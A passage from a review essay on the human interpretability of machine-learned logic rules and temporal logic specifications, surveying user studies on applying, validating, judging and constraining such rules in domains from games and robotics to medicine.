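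The programs were also unlike those that critics complain about. The longest learned strategy had seven rules, the examples contained no errors, and the researchers knew in advance what a correct answer looked like. Explain-a-LOD had a vocabulary large enough to combine bands with airlines, but Metagol had only two reactions to choose from in the chemistry task, so it could not pick an irrelevant condition. None of the experiments compared a coherent formula with an incoherent one of the same length and accuracy.

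People had also done much of the work before learning began. Researchers gave MIPlain the predicate for counting pairs, and explained pairs to both groups of players. In the sorting study, one background predicate already performed the central step of merging by taking a number from each list, comparing them, moving the smaller to the output and putting the larger back. The learner only had to work out when to repeat this step and when to stop. Chess experts gave Shapiro's program similar help by breaking an ending down into smaller questions.

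MIGO and MIPlain both learned strategies for winning the same game, in the form of logic programs. For wins in two or three moves, MIPlain's program takes less effort to apply because researchers had given the system one more predicate. The argument from generality would lead us to expect such a difference, since a strategy that logic can express may still be hard for a person to follow.

Only the Osnabrück students read learned rules as the program had written them, and they had all studied Prolog. In the game and sorting studies, participants saw text and pictures that researchers had designed, so whether the explanations helped may have depended on that design as well as on the learned rules. A 2025 trial used explanations from language models.

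### Applying a rule and knowing what it means

Forty-six students gave the grandfather program the wrong name and still answered 5.15 of its seven questions correctly on average. However, the test may not have been sensitive enough to show that people can apply a rule well without knowing what it means.

A student who wrongly thought that `p` meant "grandfather" would still score 5 out of 7 on the grandparent questions. The student would know that Bill is related in this way to Bob, that Bob is not related in this way to Bill, and that John has two such grandchildren. Only two answers would be wrong, the one about whether Mary has this relation to Jo and the one about who has it to Bob. On the chemistry test, anyone who used only the two rules beginning with `q1` would also score 5, close to the 5.24 that students averaged after trying to find the rules and then seeing Metagol's. Such averages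 show that people learned something from the rules, but they don't show that most people grasped the whole relation.

Some students described the anonymous version of grandparent as two things connected through an intermediate node. They had understood its structure, even if they hadn't connected it with families. A reader who recognises the relation as "grandparent" also knows things that are not in the rules, such as that nobody is their own grandparent and that grandparents are older than their grandchildren. The reader can use this knowledge to catch a mistake in the program or in their own reasoning. Readers couldn't check the chemistry rules this way, because real knowledge of chemistry would only have misled them.

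The game experiment came closer to testing whether people knew why their answers were right. Ai and colleagues asked some participants to describe the strategy behind their moves, and graded a description as high quality if it covered the learned rules in the right order or explained how the conditions were connected. For wins in two moves, crowdsourced participants who had seen explanations gave 2 such descriptions out of 37, and those who hadn't gave 1 out of 33. The students did better, with 9 out of 23 for those who had seen explanations and 1 out of 9 for those who hadn't. Nobody gave a high-quality description for wins in three moves. The researchers asked about wrong and hesitant moves first, so these figures understate how well people could describe their strategies overall. People can also have a skill they can't put into words.

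Other tasks would separate the two abilities better. Experimenters could change one rule and ask readers which answers would change, or give them a faulty program to repair. Readers who had only memorised a procedure would probably find these tasks difficult. McCarthy also wanted programs to be readable so that people could repair them, but none of these experiments asked anyone to do so.

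## Whether people can check behaviour against temporal logic formulas

The experiments on logic programs tested whether people could apply rules to particular cases. Temporal formulas describe what a system may do over time, and someone responsible for a robot may need to know whether everything a formula permits is acceptable. People have done poorly on tests of this, even with short formulas and with the symbols translated into English.

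### One formula and what it permits

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes traces, which are sequences of states. Suppose that a robot picks up parcels and delivers them, and that we want it to obey this formula:

`always (pickup → eventually deliver)`

In English, the formula means that whenever the robot picks something up, it makes a delivery at that moment or later. The trace "pick up, wait, deliver, wait" satisfies the formula. The trace "pick up, deliver, pick up, wait" violates it if the robot then stops, because no delivery follows the second pickup.

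The formula also allows "pick up, pick up, deliver", since the single delivery comes after both pickups. Someone who wanted a separate delivery for every pickup could easily miss this.

Two other operators are common. `next x` means x is true in the following state. `x until y` means y is true at some point and x is true in every state before then. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measurements and time limits, so an STL formula can require a robot to stay more than a metre away from people for the next 30 seconds.

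Learners derive temporal formulas from recorded traces, and researchers offer these formulas as readable descriptions of a robot's behaviour or a trained policy (the learned rule by which an agent chooses its actions). *Learning to Estimate System Specifications in Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) claims that human experts easily understand formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL). Raha and colleagues (2022) say that people typically find LTL formulas easy to interpret, and that the formulas are therefore useful as explanations. According to MIT News (2023), formulas also have a practical advantage over neural networks, because engineers can use programs called model checkers to prove what a system described in logic can and cannot do.

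Siu and colleagues found no tests with outsiders in the 25 papers they audited. Three of the papers cited social science, but none of the three built the methods they cited into their algorithms. The audit drew only on the 38 references returned by one search of one database, so it could have missed some tests.

### Does the blue team always win?

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 adults. Some were members of the public, and others came from research groups in formal methods, the use of logic to specify and verify computer systems. The test used a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red agents.

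For each starting position, participants saw an STL specification that blue's plans had to satisfy. They had to decide whether it was valid, meaning that blue would win with any plan that satisfied it. If $L(\varphi)$ is the set of plans that satisfy the specification $\varphi$, and $W$ is the set of winning plans, then $\varphi$ is valid when

$$L(\varphi) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad L(\varphi) \subseteq W.$$

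For example, a specification that only requires blue to fetch the flag and come home is invalid if a red agent stands near the route. Many plans that satisfy it would win, but it also permits a losing plan that goes straight past the red agent. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that it permitted a loss, or that no plan could satisfy it.

Each person judged 30 specifications out of a pool of 60. The specifications contained between 17 and 49 symbols and came in three formats:

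- the raw formula;
- English text, with each condition on its own line and nested conditions indented;
- a decision tree with the conditions as its questions.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. That average is above the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three answers, but below the 50% expected from answering "valid" every time, since half of the specifications in the pool were valid.

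Participants judged specifications valid more often than invalid, even when the specifications permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for a single winning plan and stopped when they found one. For a real robot, wrongly approving a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because the approved rules could allow an accident.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English text. This counts against the idea that unfamiliar symbols were the only difficulty. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, but all the specifications were fairly short.

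Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with accuracy (ρ = 0.28, p = 0.019). Participants rated their own familiarity from 1 to 5, and the researchers lowered the rating if a participant's written explanation showed a misunderstanding. The 13 participants with a rating of 4 or 5 were very confident in their answers, whether right or wrong. Education significantly predicted accuracy when the researchers considered all the factors together (p = 0.014), but the correlation between education and accuracy was not significant (p = 0.079).

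### Making people draw examples first

If people stop at the first winning plan, making them explore what a specification permits might help. Hurley, Siu and colleagues (2024) tried this with a simpler game in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. A blue agent had 30 steps to reach a target without coming within one square of any of the stationary red players. Fifty-five adults completed the experiment, each judging ten specifications as valid or invalid.

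A control group only read the specifications and answered. Two other groups used active learning, in which they had to draw three paths that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one path that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time in minutes |
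|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% ± 13% | 20 |
| Drawing paths, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.453), though those who drew paths took about twice as long. Hurley and colleagues excluded people who gave up, which left only 13 to 15 in each group, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%, which is not a clear improvement on the 45% in the first study because people now chose between two answers instead of three. On average, they scored 15 points above guessing, compared with 12 in the first study.

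Participants in the group without feedback were told to draw only paths that satisfied the specification, but 34% of their paths broke it. Some paths were off by a single time step, some ignored part of the specification, and others were too short to be meaningful. With feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 paths (21%). Many participants therefore had trouble producing an example of what a formula permits.

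Others produced good examples and still got the answer wrong. When a specification was invalid, people who answered incorrectly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They had found winning paths that the specification permitted but overlooked the losing paths it also permitted. One participant had a better method of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the target in time.

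### Misreadings of "until" and "always"

People can also misread a formula's operators before they start to think about what it permits. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied this problem after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a research talk and nobody in the audience noticed. They collected common errors from 90 students on an applied logic course. Then they tested 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and finally 11 more students, who explained their reasoning aloud.

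Many of the questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights. These are some typical errors:

| Formula | Common misreading | A trace that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| `Red until Blue` | Red may stay on forever without Blue ever coming on | Red is always on and Blue never is: this violates the formula |
| `Red until Blue` | Red must go off when Blue comes on | Red stays on when Blue comes on: this satisfies the formula |
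| `Red → next next next Red` | Whenever Red is on, it is on again three steps later | Red is on only at steps 1 and 4: this satisfies the formula, which restricts only the first state and the fourth |
| `eventually (Red and next always not Red)` | Red is on exactly once | Red is on at steps 2 and 4 only: this satisfies the formula |

Nine of the 11 students who spoke aloud made the first of these errors, and so did half of the 57. Four researchers made errors like the last one when they had to write a formula. Some of the confusion comes from English. In *Eventually, Understanding* (2026), Prasad, Greenman and colleagues compare two sentences about robots. When we read that a robot's motor is on until it reaches its destination, we assume that the motor then stops. When we read that a robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full, we might not assume that it leaves at that moment.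 Translating a formula into English can therefore add an ambiguity.

When participants translated formulas into English, 23% of the answers from the 57 students and 15% of those from the researchers were wrong. When they wrote formulas from English descriptions, 47% and 28% were wrong. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the questions in which people judged whether a trace satisfied a formula. They found signs that people were less reliable when the correct answer was no, the same bias as in their own experiment.

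A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected over 3,000 responses. The finite-trace version of the logic, LTLf, covers behaviour that ends. These are the shares of wrong answers:

| Group | Judging whether a trace satisfies a formula | Describing a formula in English | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students on two courses that taught LTLf | 2–3% | 16% | 21–25% |
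| Researchers at a symposium on LTLf | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Students new to temporal logic, in two surveys | 20–27% | 39–48% | 63–66% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so the rows are not directly comparable, but the order of difficulty is the same in each.

People also make these mistakes outside surveys. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), Prasad, Greenman and colleagues describe a website where people practise LTL. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. The most common mistake was to read an `always` into a formula that didn't contain one.

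### Hard to check without being incoherent

Learners that pick odd combinations of conditions cannot have caused any of this difficulty, because researchers wrote the capture-the-flag specifications for the experiments. The conditions concerned where an agent may go and when, in a game whose aim everyone knew. According to MIT News, each set of rules in the first study was no longer than a paragraph. So even if critics are right that general learners produce incoherent formulas, making the formulas coherent would not be enough to let people check them.

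Misread operators don't explain everything either. Hurley and colleagues used only "always" and "eventually", so nobody in their experiment could have misunderstood "until". A more general reason is that a specification permits so many behaviours. If an agent can stay still or move in any of four directions, it has $5^{30}$ possible sequences of moves in 30 steps, about $9 \times 10^{20}$. Even a specification that rules out all but one in a billion leaves almost a trillion. Readers have to reason about these in groups or search for the few that would cause trouble, and the formula doesn't indicate where to look.

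The results also fit the argument from generality. Siu told MIT News that researchers confuse having precise semantics with being interpretable to humans. A formula can specify exactly which behaviours are allowed even when a reader can't tell from it which ones they are.

Defenders of temporal logic can reply that these experiments set too hard a task. Hurley and colleagues note that checking a whole specification demands an unusual amount from the reader. Someone can understand a rule well enough to apply it without being able to work out all its consequences, just as people who know the rules of chess can't say who wins from every position. The follow-up by Greenman and colleagues supports this reply, because students who had studied the logic almost always judged single traces correctly. That task is the closest equivalent of applying a logic program to a new case. If comprehensibility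 means applying a formula correctly, short temporal formulas are comprehensible to people with training.

But this defence doesn't cover the use that makes readable formulas attractive in robotics, which is checking whether a robot is safe. An operator doing that needs to know about every plan the robot might follow, so being able to classify one plan at a time helps little.

A better reply is that software should do the checking instead of people. Both games had exact rules for winning, so a program could have answered the participants' questions. Researchers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which is checking whether those requirements capture what people want. Software is good at verification. To study validation, Hurley and colleagues used winning a game as a stand-in for aims that are hard to state exactly, such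 as watching out for cyclists. Before software can check a robot's specification against such an aim, somebody has to write the aim as a formula, and people made more mistakes writing formulas than on any other task.

### Software that asks about examples

More recent tools instead have software analyse the formulas and people judge particular behaviours. This is possible because a program can determine whether two LTL formulas are equivalent and, if they aren't, produce a trace that satisfies only one of them.

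*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents such a tool, called PICK. A user describes a requirement in English, and a language model proposes several formulas. Suppose the requirement is that a red light is on in exactly one state, and one candidate is the last formula in the table of errors. PICK might show the user a trace in which the light is on at steps 2 and 4 only. The user rejects this trace because it isn't what they meant, which counts against that candidate. The process continues until one formula or none is left. If none is left, PICK reports that no candidate matches.

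*Eventually, Understanding*, by Prasad and colleagues, reports a study of people who knew essentially nothing about LTL. The candidate formulas were answers people had given in the earlier research on misconceptions, and participants classified a median of 8 to 13 traces, depending on the problem. Across LTL and two other formal languages, PICK did significantly better than showing users the candidate formulas. This is useful evidence about tools, but it hardly supports the claim that formulas are readable, because people did better when they didn't have to read them.

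*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) is more encouraging about logic itself. People with no training in logic used an interface called ASQ-IT to build LTLf queries about how a trained agent behaves, and they accurately understood what the queries returned. Some struggled with the syntax for constraints and for relations between agents, but most said the system became easier with use. However, querying is easier than validation, because users ask for a certain kind of behaviour and look at examples, without having to think of everything the agent might do.

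Some learners now ask for reasons as well as judgements. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, give an example with a robot that carries objects. The user wants every pickup to lead to a later delivery, with no other pickup in between:

`always (pickup → next (not pickup until deliver))`

The user accepts "pick up, deliver" and rejects a trace in which both happen at once. The learner then prompts for missing requirements, and the user replies in ordinary language that the object should be delivered after a pickup. The learner turns this hint into `always (pickup → eventually deliver)` and searches first among formulas consistent with it. It then shows traces on which its current formula and another candidate disagree, such as "pick up, pick up, deliver". The user rejects that trace, which eliminates the current formula. The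 learner finds the right formula after 16 judgements, compared with 20 without the hint. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes another system that uses disagreements this way, generating traces that only one of its candidates accepts.

Roy and Huang tested their learner on 36 target formulas, and it identified all of them when it compared its current formula with every rival. On average, it needed fewer than seven judgements beyond an initial ten. But the user was simulated and always judged traces correctly. The learner discards every formula that conflicts with a judgement, so one mistake would eliminate the right formula. If a person misjudged 5% of traces, the chance of judging 16 correctly in a row would be $0.95^{16}$, or 44%. A version for real users would need a way to recover from wrong answers.

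## Whether people find short or coherent rules more convincing

Many researchers who want readable rules just keep the number of conditions low. If critics of general learners are right, that isn't enough, because a short rule can still make no sense to its reader. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow an example from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, in which very short directions to a house tell drivers to turn left at every chance unless the new road has a prime number or a president's name.

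### Long rules against short ones

Fürnkranz and colleagues ran five crowdsourcing experiments on what makes a rule plausible, and collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. The rules were about poisonous mushrooms, deaths in traffic accidents, quality of living in cities, and film ratings. The researchers wanted topics that participants could understand but couldn't judge reliably, so they would have to rely on common sense.

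Participants compared a long rule with a short one that covered about as many cases. Some of these pairs came from a program that lists all sufficiently common and accurate rules. For others, the researchers ran a learner twice from the same example, using a different score to choose conditions each time. One score, the Laplace estimate, favours conditions that quickly exclude negative cases, so its rules tend to be short. The other, an inverted version of it, favours conditions that keep as many positive cases as possible, so more conditions are needed to exclude the negative ones.

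With the Laplace estimate, for instance, the learner found the rule that mushrooms with a foul smell are poisonous. With the inverted score, it found the rule that mushrooms are poisonous if they have a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring, and a silky stalk above the ring. The first rule covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and the second covers 2,192. Neither covers any edible ones.

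In the first experiment, participants read 158 pairs of rules in plain English and said which rule in each pair was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. Fürnkranz and colleagues measured the relation between rule length and preference with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments | τ | p |
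|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic deaths | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | < 0.001 |

People did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four subject areas, and in two they preferred longer ones. The p-value for mushrooms overstates how certain that result is, because it treats 250 judgments of only ten pairs of rules as independent. A different ten pairs might have given a different result.

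Some participants may have preferred longer rules because they misread "and". Inviting "friends and colleagues" to a party usually means inviting anyone who is either. A reader who takes a rule's conditions this way will think that each extra condition adds cases, although it can only remove them. So in the second experiment, new participants had to pass a quiz that included rules with mutually exclusive conditions, which no case can satisfy. The preference for longer rules disappeared for quality of living (τ = −0.03) but remained for mushrooms (τ = 0.28, p < 0.001).

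This fits the idea that misreading "and" explains part of the preference. But the harder quiz also changed who took part. The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for quality of living, and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Those who passed may already have been more careful readers.

Long rules also have an appeal, which Michalski described in 1983. "An animal with a trunk is an elephant" is enough to identify elephants, but it tells us little about them. Adding the large ears, the tusks and the thick grey skin doesn't help us identify elephants any faster, but it gives a better idea of what an elephant is. Doctors also seem to prefer fuller descriptions. In a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred a display that gave a weight to every attribute.

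### One relevant condition may be enough

Fürnkranz and colleagues then looked for other things that make a rule plausible. In a separate task, people rated how strongly each condition would influence the prediction on its own. For the rules about quality of living, participants in the first experiment tended to prefer the rule whose conditions were more relevant on average (τ = 0.29) and the rule that contained the single most relevant condition (τ = 0.31). Both correlations are stronger than the one between preference and rule length.

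For mushrooms, people also rated the relevance of whole attributes, such as cap shape. Rules again seemed more plausible when their most relevant attribute had a higher rating (τ = 0.27), but slightly less plausible when the average rating of their attributes was higher (τ = −0.11, p = 0.018). Apparently, one good condition could make a rule convincing even if the others were weak. Relevance had no effect on the plausibility of rules about traffic deaths, perhaps because most of their conditions were groups of countries, which may correlate with accidents but don't cause them.

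People may also like long rules because a longer rule is more likely to contain a condition that strikes them as clearly relevant. Suppose that each condition has a 20% chance of doing so. A rule with four conditions then has a chance of $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, of containing at least one such condition.

This is also awkward for critics who think readers need to see how a rule's conditions belong together. These experiments measured how relevant each condition seemed to the prediction, not how the conditions were related. If one relevant condition is enough, people may accept a rule about concerts and airlines because the concerts seem relevant. The best evidence that unrelated conditions make a rule less convincing is still Paulheim's comparison of the rule about bands and airlines with the one about artists and bands, but those rules also differed in other ways.

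Familiarity seemed to matter less. People who have to guess which of two cities is larger often pick the one they have heard of, so Fürnkranz and colleagues expected rules with well-known terms to be more plausible. They estimated how well known a term was using PageRank, which measures how central a page is in a network, on the links between Wikipedia articles. None of the correlations between these estimates and plausibility was statistically significant, but links between articles are only a rough guide to what crowdworkers recognise.

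### Neurologists and conditions that point the wrong way

Participants in these experiments were not experts, and nobody asked them to act on a rule. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, asked two neurologists about rules for spotting early dementia. The learner FOCL had derived the rules from patients' age, sex, education and answers to two standard memory and orientation tests.

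Some of FOCL's rules classified patients as normal based on conditions that doctors would count as signs of impairment. One rule applied to patients who had more than five years of education, did not know the date, and could not name a nearby street. Another applied to patients over 86 who needed more than two repetitions before they could recite an address. Of these conditions, only the education would not count as a sign of impairment.

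Pazzani and colleagues traced such conditions to two causes. A learner chooses the later conditions in a rule from the few cases that satisfy the earlier ones, so it is more likely to choose one that fits by coincidence. Several conditions may also fit about equally well, and the learner picks whichever scores slightly higher. In an earlier study, Murphy and Pazzani had found more than 25,000 decision trees that fitted all 20 training examples.

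Pazzani and colleagues therefore let users specify the direction of each variable's effect. For example, more errors in recalling an address could count only as evidence of impairment. FOCL then ignored any condition that violated these constraints. Over 50 trials, it was 90.7% accurate with the constraints and 90.6% without them. The rule lists it learned without the constraints had 4.65 conditions on average, of which 2.13 violated them.

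The two neurologists each read 16 ordinary lists and 16 constrained ones in random order. They rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each list when screening patients. One had worked on the project for about a year and knew its aim, while the other had no connection with it.

| | Neurologist on the project | Independent neurologist |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of ordinary lists | 3.25 | 0.25 |
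| Average rating of constrained lists | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and number of wrong-way conditions | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and total number of conditions | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Both neurologists rated the constrained lists significantly higher (p < 0.001), and wrong-way conditions affected their ratings more than length did. But a rating of 2.38 out of 10 is still very low, so the result shows only that the independent neurologist was less unwilling to use the constrained lists. The study was also unlikely to find a large effect of length, because the learner had already shortened the lists and they varied little in length.

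A later study by Pazzani's group, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), added a second medical problem, assessing the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were at least as accurate as the others, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

### Concepts that are hard to learn

Length has a clearer effect when people have to learn a concept for themselves. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman measured a concept's complexity by the length of the shortest equivalent formula, counting every appearance of a variable, with or without "not". For example, $(a \land b) \lor (a \land \neg b)$ has a complexity of 1 because it is equivalent to $a$, while $(a \land b) \lor (\neg a \land \neg b)$ has a complexity of 4 because it has no shorter equivalent.

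Each concept was an invented species of amoeba. The amoebas differed in the number, size, shape and shading of their nuclei. Participants saw every possible amoeba on one screen, sorted into members and non-members of a species, and could study them for five seconds per amoeba in the smaller group. They then saw the amoebas one at a time and had to say which belonged. Across 215 people and 41 types of concept, performance fell as complexity rose. Two factors, complexity and whether the smaller group was labelled as the species, together explained about half of the variation in performance.

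Feldman also explained an older result. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied the six types of concept that divide eight objects with three features into two groups of four. The types have complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. People find the more complex types harder, and the three with complexity 6 about equally hard.

People found parity, here with three features, the hardest type, even though no concept that depends on all three features has a shorter formula in a language with "exclusive or". Logic alone can't determine which vocabulary to use when measuring length, but experiments can show which vocabulary best predicts what people find difficult. Here "and", "or" and "not" predicted difficulty better than a language with "exclusive or".

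The psychologist Nick Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called this an important result in a restricted domain and asked how far it would generalise. People know nothing about these amoebas that would connect the size of a nucleus with its shading. A computer also randomly assigned the features to their places in each formula. Knowledge of the subject therefore could not make one concept more coherent than another, so coherence could not offset the effect of length.

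Length also matters when people have the rules in front of them. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Johan Huysmans and others, in which people who used larger tables, trees and rule sets gave fewer correct answers, took longer and felt less confident. Rok Piltaver and others later found a clear relation between the size of decision trees and how hard they are to use.

The number of conditions in a rule doesn't measure the effort of learning new terms. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes an experiment with rules about aliens. A set of rules might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and then use "windy" in later lines. The definition adds something to read but shortens those lines. The researchers expected new terms to slow readers down, but less than long conditions that spell out the same meaning. A follow-up,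 *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), tested the hypothesis that people are faster when a recurring combination of conditions has a name. An invented predicate did not generally raise the scores of the students who read programs about family relations, which gives this idea little support.

### Why a longer rule can be both harder and more convincing

These results are compatible because the participants had different tasks. Feldman's participants had to work out a concept in a few seconds and remember it, and those in Huysmans's study had to apply what they read. The crowdworkers only had to say which of two rules they found more believable, so the extra conditions added only a few seconds of reading. Someone picking mushrooms would have to check five things to apply the long rule, but would only have to smell the mushroom to apply the short one.

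The formulas also differed in structure. The rules in the crowdsourcing experiments were lists of conditions joined by "and", which a reader can check one at a time. Feldman's longer formulas mixed "and" with "or", so people had to keep several alternatives in mind.

Finally, the effect of length may depend on what readers know. In 2011, Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson asked 100 students to compare learned models of two subjects. The students found larger models more understandable for employment contracts, which the researchers expected them to know something about, and smaller models more understandable for fitting contact lenses. If this holds generally, extra conditions help readers who can relate them to something they know and burden those who can't. That would support the view that coherence matters, although the two sets of models differed in more than how familiar their subjects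 were.

### When a convincing rule is wrong

People can find a rule convincing for bad reasons. In a famous experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination. They then had to say whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In all, 85% chose the second answer. It can't be the more probable one, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

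$$P(\text{teller and feminist}) \le P(\text{teller}).$$

Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. They proposed that people judge the probability of something by how well it matches a typical case. The description of Linda fits a feminist but not a bank teller, so adding "feminist" to "bank teller" improves the match while lowering the probability.

A preference for longer rules isn't necessarily the same mistake. In Linda's case, the extra detail is part of the claim, so it can't make the claim more probable. An extra condition in a rule narrows the cases the prediction covers, and the prediction may be more reliable for those cases. But judging by resemblance can still mislead readers, because conditions that together match a familiar pattern will seem right whether or not the data support them. The rule that countries with conflicts and no schools are corrupt was convincing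 in this way, even though "no schools" meant only that a database listed none.

Telling people the evidence for a rule may not correct such an impression. In their third experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues told people each rule's confidence (the share of the cases it covers that it gets right) and its support (how many cases it is based on). One rule predicted that English-language films are rated as bad, which was true of 518 out of 995 films, or 52%. Another predicted the same for English-language films released in 2010, which was true of 29 out of 55, or 53%. That difference is well within chance, which typically shifts a share of 55 films by nearly seven percentage points. Yet people found rules with higher confidence more plausible (τ = 0.24, p < 0.001), while support had no significant effect (τ = −0.08). Longer rules tend to have higher confidence and lower support, so readers who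 neglect support will favour them too often.

In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) discuss this and 19 other biases that could affect readers of rules. They suggest writing "80 out of 100 films" instead of "80%", since people make fewer errors of judgment with counts. Counts may not be enough, because participants in the third experiment saw both counts and percentages and still neglected support.

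Readers may also test a false rule without discovering that it is false. Kliegr and colleagues describe a 1960s task in which Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sequences. Someone who suspects that the numbers rise by two will try 3, 5, 7 and be told that it fits. But the rule is only that the numbers rise, so sequences chosen to fit the guess will never reveal the mistake. People who checked temporal formulas may have made a similar mistake when they stopped at the first winning plan.

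It can still be rational to prefer rules that agree with what we know. If two rules make the data equally probable, then by Bayes' rule only prior knowledge can favor one over the other. A neurologist who distrusts a rule because it counts forgetting the date as a sign of health is using evidence from many patients outside the sample.

Pazzani and colleagues found some support for this when they reversed all their constraints, so that, for instance, greater age could count only against dementia. Accuracy fell significantly, from about 90.7% to 88.1%, so the doctors' expectations did contain information about patients. This reply is weaker for the crowdsourced judgments, because Fürnkranz and colleagues deliberately picked subjects on which participants could not judge whether a rule was true.

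Prior knowledge can also be wrong, and Pazzani and colleagues accept that an unexpected condition might lead to a discovery if accuracy depended on it. They planned to let the learner use such conditions when no others were informative enough. With strict constraints, FOCL can't return a rule that contradicts the doctors' expectations, whatever the data contain, so a matching rule isn't evidence that the expectations are right.

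## Whether learned formulas can be made coherent, and whether that helps

If learners return incoherent rules because they select only for fit and length, changing the selection criteria should help. Some researchers have added coherence to the score or had experts supply constraints. Others simplify the explanation shown to readers or use a language model to reword it.

### Scoring how closely conditions are related

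Most learners ignore the labels of attributes. In *Learning Semantically Coherent Rules*, a bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, Gabriel argued that rules should make sense, so the labels of their attributes should be related in meaning. Gabriel, Paulheim and Janssen (2014) built this idea into a learner in a paper of the same title. Their learner finds one rule at a time, as Aleph does, but also takes into account how closely a rule's conditions are related.

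Mahya and Fürnkranz, in *Extraction of Semantically Coherent Rules from Interpretable Models*, measure this with a taxonomy, in which each concept belongs to a more general one. For two concepts $a$ and $b$, let $c$ be the most specific category that contains both, and let $d$ be a concept's depth, counting the top of the taxonomy as 1. Their similarity is

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{2\,d(c)}{d(a)+d(b)}.$$

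Suppose that theatres and concert halls are venues, venues are buildings, and buildings are things. Airlines are companies, companies are organisations, and organisations are things. If "thing" is at depth 1, theatres, concert halls and airlines are all at depth 4. The most specific category that theatres and concert halls share is "venue", at depth 3, so their similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. Theatres and airlines share only "thing", so their similarity is 2/8, or 0.25.

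Even a small weight on similarity can change which rule the learner chooses. The earlier rule about theatres and airlines scored 0.870 for fit, and the one about theatres and concert halls scored 0.864. If fit counts for 95% of the total and similarity for 5%, the totals are 0.839 and 0.858, so the learner chooses the second rule. Any similarity weight above about 1.2% would lead to the same choice.

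Mahya and Fürnkranz start from several sets of rules that other programs learned from the same data. Their program groups the attributes by how close they are in a network built from WordNet, a database of English words, and ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge. It then builds new rules one condition at a time, balancing the usual score against the similarity of the attributes. Mahya and Fürnkranz report that the new rules were more coherent by their measure, less complex, and about as accurate as the originals. We would expect this if many formulas fit the data about equally well, as they did in Shapiro's chess endings.

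But related words don't guarantee a coherent rule. One of their examples of a highly coherent rule set, for predicting who earns a high salary, contains a rule for people who are married and are wives. Nearly every wife is married, so requiring marriage as well barely narrows the rule. An example of low coherence is a rule for people who are married, are at least 44 and have a master's degree. Age and education are far apart in a taxonomy, but most readers know that both tend to raise pay.

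The corruption rule from Explain-a-LOD raises the same difficulty. A taxonomy would probably class military conflicts as events and schools as institutions, so the rule would get a low similarity score, although readers found it very plausible.

Mahya and Fürnkranz evaluated their rules by accuracy and by the coherence score, which they treat as an indirect measure of how well people would understand the rules. A test with readers would need to compare rules of equal length, because otherwise nobody could tell whether relatedness or lower complexity had helped.

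### Constraints and relevance rankings from experts

Another approach is to tell the learner which combinations make no sense. *ESC-Rules* (Glauer, West and colleagues, 2022) did this for a system that predicts how well stop-smoking programmes will work. The data covered 1,198 groups of clinical trial participants, with 77 features for each group, such as their average age and whether they received a pill.

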